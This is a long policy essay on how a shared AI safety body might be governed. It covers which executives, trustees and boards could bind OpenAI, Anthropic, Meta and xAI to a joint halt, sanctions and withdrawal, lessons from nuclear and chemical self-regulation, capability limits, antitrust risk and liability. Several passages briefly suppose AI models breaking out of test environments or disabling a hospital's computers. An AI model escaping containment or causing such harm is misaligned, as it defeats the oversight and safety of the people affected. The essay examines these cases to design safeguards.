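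OpenAI's executives have offered to join a common commitment. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain limits until they understand their models better. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Asianet Newsable, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that he hoped the field could agree on common limits.

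Altman could probably commit OpenAI to holding a model back, because nothing in the agreement stops management from being more cautious than the committee. He couldn't promise that OpenAI would release a model once a shared body had cleared it, because the committee could still halt the release. A broader promise to obey all future votes would probably need the committee's approval, but that depends on which actions the contract covers. OpenAI hasn't published this information, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring.

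The company's board could reverse a commitment by Altman, and the Foundation could replace that board. The second check is limited because in September 2026 every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so an appeal from the company to the Foundation would reach almost the same people. OpenAI had promised that at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, but with about a month left it had not named one. Not For Private Gain also points out that two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

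On safety matters, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule would work well for votes in a shared body, but it covers only issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which clearly include a vote on OpenAI's own model but may not include one on Google's. It also applies only to directors, and a policy executive might hold OpenAI's seat instead. A shared body could ask each member to adopt the same rule for its representative and for anyone who instructs that representative.

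These arrangements could change if OpenAI sells shares to the public. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made a listing difficult (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board, while its seven founders control general shareholder votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the five share classes in the amended prospectus.

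| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share; 49.9% of general votes between them |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | One share with 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No ordinary votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

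Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven decide. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, need two of the other five to vote with them. On general matters that need a simple majority, the founders' 50.1% outvotes the ordinary shareholders even if they all agree.

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, thezvi notes, so they can't use those shares to influence how Anthropic votes in a shared body. Their own votes on Anthropic's models would still be a problem, because both companies profit when Anthropic does well.

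The Trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders and other Class A shareholders elect the other three, who include both Amodeis, according to The Straits Times. The trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026. The Trust also advises management on major decisions about AI risks, as CNA reported, but its published powers do not include approving or halting a release.

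Amodei could therefore probably commit Anthropic to a joint halt, subject to the board. The Trust's four directors could outvote the other three and reverse him, unless the decision needed a larger majority. The trustees can't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to persuade their directors to do it or elect new ones. That could take longer than a thirty-day halt, so OpenAI's committee is better placed to intervene in a single release. The Trust has more influence over who runs the company for the next ten years.

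The trustees can also lose their power. When Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, it let a large majority of shareholders change or end the arrangement. thezvi reads the new prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, probably through the employees' Class E votes. If that is right, the chief executive and his co-founders could join with staff to remove the main check on themselves.

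The founders' special votes begin to expire when no more than two founders or their successors remain. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Ordinary shareholders would then find it harder to change Anthropic's position quickly, whether toward more caution or less.

### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's votes through special shares, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. He could commit Meta to a joint decision in one phone call. Meta's directors could formally reverse him, but he could replace them at the next election. Elon Musk has similar power over xAI through SpaceX. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and its share structure gives him significant extra votes.

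Companies can easily make and withdraw such promises. In April 2023, xAI registered as a benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose, but it ended that status in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, reports that xAI made the change quietly and was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later. If Musk withdrew from a shared body's decision, no trustee or committee at xAI could hold the firm to it.

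The agreements and filings don't mention votes in a shared safety body, so the answers below are inferences from each person's or group's general powers.

| Developer | Could the chief executive commit the firm to a joint halt? | Who could reverse the commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably, but not to a release | The company's board, or the Foundation by replacing that board |
| Anthropic | Probably, subject to the board | The board, where the Trust elects four of seven directors |
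| Meta | Yes | In practice, only Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Yes | In practice, only Musk |

Google is different because the head of its AI laboratory reports to the chief executive of the whole company. A representative from Google DeepMind might support a halt and then discover that Google's management had already promised the model to cloud customers. A shared body should therefore ask each firm to name both the person who will attend and the person who can bind the firm.

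### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior has the right to decide but may know less than a subordinate. It makes sense for a superior who hasn't studied the options to accept the subordinate's recommendation if their interests are similar enough.

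Suppose that in 20% of cases a safety committee judges for itself whether a model is safe. In the others it accepts management's view, and management has studied the model properly in 90% of those. The committee then makes 20% of the decisions and management 72%, and in the remaining 8% nobody has an informed view. If the committee hires enough staff to judge half the models itself, management's share falls to 45%.

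In the model, more scrutiny also gives subordinates less reason to study a question, because they expect to lose the argument more often. If management's chance of having an informed view fell from 90% to 70% after the committee hired its staff, the share of cases in which nobody has an informed view would rise from 5% to 15%. A safety committee should therefore require management to keep testing, and not assume that its own staff can replace that work.

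OpenAI's committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. This suggests that management has most of the real authority. But Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance. He said its requests for more data had also delayed other models. OpenAI hasn't said which models were delayed or for how long, so it's hard to tell whether the committee changed important decisions or only postponed them by a few days.

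In November 2023 OpenAI's board had the formal authority to fire Sam Altman but could not keep him out. The non-profit's directors controlled the company and had no duty to increase its profits. After they fired him, reportedly in part over safety, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors also put pressure on the board. Altman returned after five days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* adds that the staff held valuable shares in OpenAI, so they stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

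Microsoft and the employees had no votes on the board, but they had power because the company couldn't operate without them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this kind of power comes from better information instead. A shared safety body would face a similar problem if a firm's safety lead voted for a halt that its engineers and investors opposed. The vote would count, but the people who had to carry out the halt might refuse.

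Formal rights also matter only when something triggers them. In an abstract published by LexBlog, Andrew Goldblatt argues that OpenAI's controls miss sustained commercial pressure that never reaches a formal checkpoint. He compares how OpenAI and Anthropic acted during a dispute with the US Defense Department in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the government's demands and OpenAI did not visibly do so, although OpenAI had the more elaborate safeguards. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader. Two firms in one dispute are thin evidence, but the comparison is a reason to examine a firm's charter and how its leaders have behaved.

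### Should safety staff or trustees hold the vote?

The argument for taking the vote away from management is based on incentives. Chief executives have reason to be lenient about one another's models, and trustees who own no shares have less reason to be. Safety staff also understand the evidence better, and a rival might trust their vote more because they aren't responsible for sales.

Giving a firm's vote to its safety staff or trustees helps more when more firms do it. In the earlier example, five lenient developers, each of which votes to stop an unsafe model 40% of the time, stop 31.7% of such models by majority vote. Suppose safety staff or trustees would vote to stop 70%. If they hold one firm's vote, the board stops 42.1% of unsafe models. If they hold three, it stops 65.5%, and if they hold all five, 83.7%. A shared body should therefore make this arrangement a condition of membership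 instead of leaving it to whichever firm is most willing.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, make the strongest case against trustees. They accept the usual worry that people with a public mission but no stake in the company will give in to investors. They add that such people may also do too much, because investors can't replace them and nothing rewards them for succeeding.

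Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever eventually gave the licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream. The directors had harmed the investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, because Altman returned and several safety-minded researchers later left.

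The warning is useful, but two failures can't show how often such arrangements fail. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes. Both boards took drastic action against their own companies, whereas a trustee in a shared body would cast one of several votes on a limited question. Kolter's two delays suggest that a narrow power can work without a crisis.

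Delay is a more practical objection. Fried told Gioino that needing the agreement of Anthropic's Trust or its directors could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Trustees who meet every few weeks would be a poor choice to cast an emergency vote. Safety staff can act faster, but they depend on the firm for their salaries, and many own its shares. A job in safety doesn't by itself make someone independent, since employees with shares helped reverse the board's decision in 2023.

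Dividing votes by subject would avoid most of these problems. Management could vote on fees, staffing and the body's budget, since it has to find the money. A safety lead could vote on models, using criteria approved in advance by the trustees or an independent board committee. The chief executive could give the safety lead new evidence but couldn't change the vote without asking the same trustees or committee. The Safety and Security Committee could fill the oversight role at OpenAI, as could the board's safety and risk committee at Anthropic. Meta and xAI would have to create a similar committee, and Zuckerberg or Musk could still abolish it.

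## What a vote obliges firms to do: sanctions, withdrawal and competition law

Even a vote by an independent safety lead achieves little if the losing developer can ignore it. A shared safety body doesn't control its members' computers, so its decisions bind a developer only when defying them would hurt the developer more than obeying. The penalty can be the loss of membership, or it can come from a contract, an insurer, customers or a statute. Most promises AI developers have made to one another so far carry no such penalty. Competition law complicates sanctions, because one strong enough to make rivals delay their products together could also make their agreement illegal.

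### What could make a decision binding

Members could sign a contract promising to hold back a model for thirty days if the board votes for a delay. If one broke the promise, the others could sue for damages but would struggle to show how much money a rival's unsafe release had cost them. The contract could set the damages in advance, though US courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment rather than an estimate of the loss. A court order to stop the release would be more useful, provided a judge could hear the case in time.

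Expulsion from a voluntary body is a weaker threat, and withholding warnings from an expelled firm also puts its users at risk.

Customers can apply more pressure. In 2006 five payment-card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, set up a council to write a common standard for protecting card data. The card companies, not the council, enforce the standard through their contracts with banks, which pass the penalties on to shops. A shop that accepts cards is therefore bound by the standard even if it doesn't join the council. Banks and hospitals could likewise refuse to buy an AI model that had not passed a shared test. This would put less pressure on developers of free chatbots, whose users don't negotiate contracts.

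A statute covers the most developers because it applies even to those that never joined the body. By statute, the electricity industry's reliability standards bind non-members too once the federal regulator approves them.

### Leaving as an informal veto

Suppose a halt costs a developer $10 million a day, and leaving the shared body would cost it $60 million in lost information and reputation. The developer would accept a halt of up to six days. The other members can vote for thirty, but they know the developer would then leave, so they have reason to propose six. If an insurer charged firms outside the body an extra $140 million, the longest acceptable halt would rise to 20 days. The written rules give the developer no veto, but because it is free to leave, it has one in effect over any halt that would cost it more than leaving.

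A single departure can also undo the agreement. In the earlier example, four developers that all delay each lose 3 units and gain 4. If one leaves, the other three each lose 3 and gain 3, so they no longer benefit from delaying. The firm that left gains 3 if the others keep delaying, but nothing if they stop too. A firm that expects them to stop therefore does better by staying. This deterrent only works if the others find out quickly, since a firm that secretly broke the agreement could gain before they reacted.

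A notice period would make it harder for members to veto a decision by leaving. If members had to give six months' notice and obey any vote taken during that time, a developer could not escape a thirty-day halt by resigning on the day of the vote. The rule would need to be in a binding contract, and some developers might refuse to join on those terms.

Appeals without any of these supports have a poor record. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in large training runs, but no developer paused. Firms outside the agreement also give members a reason to leave. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), US developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, an argument a member could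 make even if every American rival had complied.

### How nuclear operators police one another

US electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The accident had damaged public trust in all of them, and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other operators spends around two weeks at each plant, watching how people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5, without a vote by its members.

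INPO keeps the ratings confidential, but the operators' chief executives learn one another's results at a closed annual meeting. Joseph Rees, in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how uncomfortable this is for the head of a badly rated plant. A poor rating also raises insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own together, bases them partly on the ratings. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO, and federal rules oblige operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up after an accident, so a company can't easily leave INPO.

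For years, INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on the regulator, because executives who ignored their peers could expect the government to intervene.

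The typical US reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to this drop, but the regulator was also demanding more over the same period, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. INPO also missed a serious fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

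AI developers could easily copy the ratings and the closed meeting. The link to insurance would be harder to copy because the largest developers can absorb heavy losses themselves and so need insurers less. AI developers also compete for customers, so an OpenAI engineer who fixed a flaw in Google's model would be helping a competitor. US electricity companies mostly avoided this problem when their engineers helped run each other's reactors in the 1980s, because most of them were local monopolies.

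### Responsible Care and membership without penalties

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker sanctions. Responsible Care began in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the programme in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters, and to report their own progress. The association could expel companies that broke the codes, but it did not expel any in the 1990s, and nobody outside a company had to check its reports.

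Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They took each plant's toxic emissions from a federal register, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared the total with the normal level for a plant of that size in the same line of business. With ten years of data, they could see whether members improved faster than non-members once the programme had begun.

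The firms that joined tended to pollute more for their size than those that stayed out. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that it is hard to make self-regulation work without explicit sanctions, because firms can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

The study relied on emissions figures from the firms themselves, and members may have reported more honestly than non-members. Firms also chose whether to join, so the two groups may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for that choice, using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that the programme raised a member plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to a comparable plant outside it, a worse result than King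 and Lenox had found.

The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents in another paper from 2013, estimating that joining Responsible Care made an accident about 69% less likely. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from everyday pollution. Voluntary rules may help companies do what already suits them. A shared AI body without sanctions might therefore do more to keep models from breaking out of test environments, which embarrasses their developers, than to delay a profitable release.

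Sanctions can also change who joins. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, attracted firms that polluted more than average. A forest-products programme that expelled companies for breaking its rules attracted cleaner ones. Four programmes are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits the theory that careless firms avoid programmes that might expel them. The US chemical association began to require outside certification for Responsible Care in the mid-2000s.

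### What AI developers have promised one another

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page document signed by President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, for example for hacking or help with biological weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
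- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor or require companies to publish the audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method. A developer could therefore meet all its commitments by hiring a lenient auditor and not publishing the report.

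Each company made these promises for itself, and the Accord gives none of them a say over another's model. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the companies' shared belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Their only joint commitment is to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The Accord has no voting rule for these meetings, and a company that disliked a proposed standard could decline to adopt it. The signatories did accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

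The Paris call of 9 November 2026 involves more joint work but has a different membership. According to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with four civil-society organisations and ten companies. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as Synthesia, which makes AI video software. Cohere also signed, less than two months after its head accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel.

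ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the commitments. The signatories agreed to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. They also agreed to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents and to study whether to set up a specific mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems. The French presidency's statement set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

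The repository could still put some pressure on firms. If results appear in a standard format, customers and journalists can see which developer has published nothing. But the developers decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and a failed test for weapons knowledge would probably count as sensitive.

### Who would decide that a limit had been reached

The proposals of November 2026 go further, because they would restrict how capable a model may become. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". OpenAI's proposals give the most detail on the trigger.

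On 22 November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called for an industry standard that would set a first limit on development and the milestones developers must reach before passing it. He did not name the limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safeguards improved. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

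OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so developers would promise not to train a model whose perplexity falls below an agreed number.

A perplexity score means little unless everyone measures it in the same way. Suppose a model needs 3,000 bits to encode a test passage, which is a standard measure of how well it predicts the passage. If the model divides the passage into 1,000 pieces, it needs 3 bits per piece and its perplexity is 2³, or 8. If it divides the same passage into 1,500 pieces, it needs 2 bits per piece and its perplexity is 2², or 4. Its predictions are equally good in both cases. The members would also have to keep the passage secret, because a model that had seen it in training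 would predict it unusually well. Later training can also add abilities that perplexity doesn't measure, which is one reason to use other tests.

News accounts of OpenAI's proposals don't mention an independent body to check whether a model has reached the limit. Without one, each developer would measure its own model and announce the result. OpenAI has started publishing its perplexity results, despite their value to competitors, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Publishing the results helps, but someone still has to verify them.

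If a shared body took on this job, its members would have to decide whether a model had reached the limit and whether its developer could monitor it well enough to go further. Once the test exists, measurement can settle the first question, but the second takes judgement. The leading developer would have reason to vote that its monitoring was good enough, and its rivals would have reason to vote that it was not, since a limit they have not yet reached does not restrict them and gives them time to catch up. Independent testers would be better placed to decide both questions, with the members voting in advance only on the test and the limit.

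Amodei would give the decision to the government. Under his 30 November proposal, state agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The authorities could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The shorter period may reflect how cautious a company thinks it can be when its rivals have made no such promise.

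The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A private evaluator might hesitate to report a breach by a client that pays so much. Others reject adjustable limits. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would remove the vote on when to raise the limit, but someone would still have to decide which models the ban covers.

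### Why rivals can't simply agree to delay

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A developer that decides alone to delay its model doesn't break this law, but developers that promise to follow the result of a joint vote have made an agreement, and the minutes can be used to prove it.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", or automatically, whatever the justification. Felstead warns that a court could place a joint pause in this category, because the members would be promising not to develop or sell their products.

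A court that applied the rule of reason might still refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and an industry may not decide otherwise.

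Felstead thinks AI developers might have a better case, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But until a court agrees, a company's lawyers must consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

Competition enforcers have learned from experience not to be reassured when firms say they are acting for the public. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over a joint programme that was supposed to help solve the smog problem. It alleged that they had agreed to delay equipment that reduces exhaust pollution and to install it only on a common date, so that none would gain by going first. The defendants settled without admitting wrongdoing.

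Sanctions add to the antitrust risk. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative does not automatically break the law by expelling a member, but it left room for a stricter approach when the group controls something firms need to compete. A shared AI body's certificate might meet that description if hospitals and banks bought only certified models. ProMarket raises a similar concern about Project Glasswing, in which 40 large firms share security information and have access to an advanced model. Companies outside the project could argue that its members are jointly refusing to deal with them. An AI body would therefore need clear criteria for expulsion and a fair hearing, especially if expulsion would seriously harm the firm.

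### A vote on a test and a vote on a release date

The law is more lenient toward common standards, because a shared test can help customers compare products. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to them, but members that rig the process can be held liable, as the steel producer Allied Tube was.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some further protection, and Congress extended it to standards organisations in 2004. The act requires courts to apply the rule of reason. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in time is also liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this protection partial for agreements to slow development.

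The act generally doesn't protect an agreement that restricts the members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to stop the misuse of confidential information. A cap on each developer's own training runs looks like such an agreement. The act protects a standards organisation but not the companies that take part in it, and the organisation must have an open process, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A board made up only of developers would probably fail the balance requirement, so giving votes to other interest groups also has a legal advantage.

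Felstead compares several ways of arranging a pause and finds that stronger commitments carry more competition-law risk. The table applies his reasoning to the votes a shared body might hold. The ratings are rough because no court has ruled on such a case.

| Decision | What the developers commit to | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about a dangerous flaw | Sharing safety information, without prices or launch plans | Low |
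| Adopt a common test | Measuring models in the same way, with each firm free to act on its own result | Low if the process is open and balanced |
| Sign separate contracts with the same auditor | Pausing when the auditor's tests call for it | Higher, because one firm's failed test can stop another's work |
| Vote to delay a model | Keeping a product off the market for an agreed time | High |
| Obey a law that requires a halt | Following the law | Low |

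Suppose the seven developers vote that a model passes a test if it breaks out of its test environment in no more than one of 1,000 runs. If the vote only sets this standard, a firm whose model fails in five runs can still release it, and its customers and insurers can decide for themselves how to respond. If the members also promise not to release any model that fails, the standard starts to limit output. A vote to hold back one rival's model for thirty days is even harder to defend, because the voting firms know their own launch dates and may profit from the delay.

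The card companies' arrangement fits this distinction, because the council writes the standard and each company decides separately how to enforce it. AI developers could vote together on the test and leave any decision to block a release to a regulator. But a dangerous model could then be released if its developer didn't mind the bad publicity and no regulator had the power to act.

### Whether developers need an exemption

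In September 2026 Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Lawfare argues that the perception of legal risk alone can deter cautious companies, even from cooperation that a court would allow.

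In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC began consulting the public on new guidance for collaborations. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include "safe harbours", meaning published conditions under which safety work would not break the rules. Such guidance would reassure lawyers about tests and warnings, but it would do less for a joint pause, since private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Enforcers are also not uniformly encouraging. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted America to be an AI giant but also wanted companies to stay within the law on information-sharing and collaboration.

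Critics see the waiver as a way to build a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic is raising its rivals' costs by accepting outside evaluators voluntarily and then asking governments to impose them on everyone else. The warning about what the rules might contain is fair, but it applies to legislation as much as to a waiver. Without the waiver, large developers could still lobby for rules that suit them, and competition law generally permits them to do so together.

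A narrower bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), was before the U.S. Senate in July. It would protect companies that exchange information or make agreements for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with certain AI security risks, including tampering with a model and copying its capabilities without permission. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* criticizes the lack of cooperation among US companies to stop such copying. The bill would help a shared body circulate warnings about attacks. It is less suited to a pause called because a model is too capable, and members would struggle to prove an exclusive purpose if the pause also helped some of them catch up.

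An exemption would allow developers to keep a promise to delay but would not oblige them to, so a member could still leave when the delay became expensive. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because a company that stops when the law requires it isn't conspiring with anyone and can't opt out. He also thinks a statute is the least likely solution in the near term. The Democrats' gains in the November elections could bring more pressure in Congress for AI rules, but Trump opposes broad restrictions on development.

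## Records, review and liability: who answers for a joint decision

A statute or exemption that let developers follow a joint vote would not settle who is responsible for a mistaken vote. Suppose five firms clear a model by four votes to one, and it later disables a hospital's computers. The developer can cite the board's approval, and the board can attribute the decision to its members. Each of the four firms that voted yes can truthfully say the model would have been released without its vote. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, when writing about officials who share in government decisions.

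The excuse that a firm's own vote made no difference would often be true. In the earlier example of five lenient developers, a majority vote releases 68 of every 100 unsafe models. In 34 of those cases at least four firms vote for release, so none of them could have stopped the model by changing its own vote. A firm that expects to have this excuse also has less reason to study the evidence.

In 1972, a federal court in New York considered claims from the families of 13 children injured by blasting caps in a series of accidents. The families often couldn't tell which company had made the cap, so they sued six manufacturers, almost the whole US industry, along with its trade association. The court let the claims proceed because the companies might have controlled the risk together, for example through a common practice of not printing warnings on individual caps. The minutes of a shared governance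 body's vote to release a particular model would be more direct evidence of joint control than a common industry practice.

### Members, regulators, courts and the public

A body is accountable to anyone who can demand an explanation and act if it is inadequate. Members can replace a director or withhold fees, but they rarely complain about a decision that suits them all. A regulator can reverse a decision, but only if a law gives it that authority. Courts can award damages, though usually long after the harm and only if somebody sues. The public can put pressure on legislators or stop buying a product if it finds out what happened.

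Courts, customers and regulators need different records. A court wants to know who had seen a failed test and when, while a customer mainly needs the result and the reasons for it. These needs also conflict. A board that explains its doubts candidly to a regulator creates documents that lawyers for a hospital harmed by the decision can later ask for, so the board's lawyers may prefer very short minutes.

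### What to record about a vote

| Record | What outsiders learn | Likely effect on voters |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Only the outcome | A safety lead can vote against the employer's wishes, but nobody can question a careless vote |
| Published totals | How divided the board was | Each firm can claim to have been in the minority, unless the vote was unanimous |
| Named votes with reasons | Who voted which way, and why | Outsiders can compare a firm's votes over time, but voters may play safe |

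Publishing named votes could help developers enforce the leniency that outsiders hope it will expose. If two developers secretly agree to go easy on each other's models, named votes let each check that the other kept the bargain, which a secret ballot would prevent. A body could reduce this problem by giving the named votes to an independent secretary at once and to everyone else some months later.

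Published reasons can reveal a contradiction that vote totals do not show. For example, the rules might require a halt if both a flaw is real and the developer's safeguards against it are inadequate.

| Firm | Is the flaw real? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Halt |
| B and C | Yes | No | Release |
| D and E | No | Yes | Release |
| Majority | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | Release, 4 to 1 |

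When a halt requires two grounds, a majority of members may accept each ground while only a minority accepts both, so the vote to halt fails. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. An outsider who saw only the vote total would think the case for a halt was weak. The body should decide in advance whether members vote on each ground or only on the halt itself. Voting on each ground seems better for safety decisions, because the developer and any later reviewer can then examine each finding separately.

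### When the Federal Reserve opened its transcripts

The best evidence on publishing deliberations comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. All 19 members join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that only the minutes survived. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept nearly complete transcripts. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay and later extended the policy to new meetings. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would stop members from offering "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions".

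The discovery let researchers compare meetings that members had thought were private with meetings they knew would become public. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used this comparison to test whether publication discouraged disagreement. At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and the committee voted. For meetings between 1989 and 1997, Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each member spoke against his proposal and whether the member's vote matched what they had said.

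After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud, even after accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Their votes did not change, which is what one would expect if the transcripts caused the change in what members said, since the Fed had published votes all along. But the unchanged votes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the committee was nearly always close to unanimous and its votes had little room to change. Members also became less likely to object in the discussion and then vote yes. For a safety body, a complete list of votes can therefore look the same while the discussion behind it gets worse.

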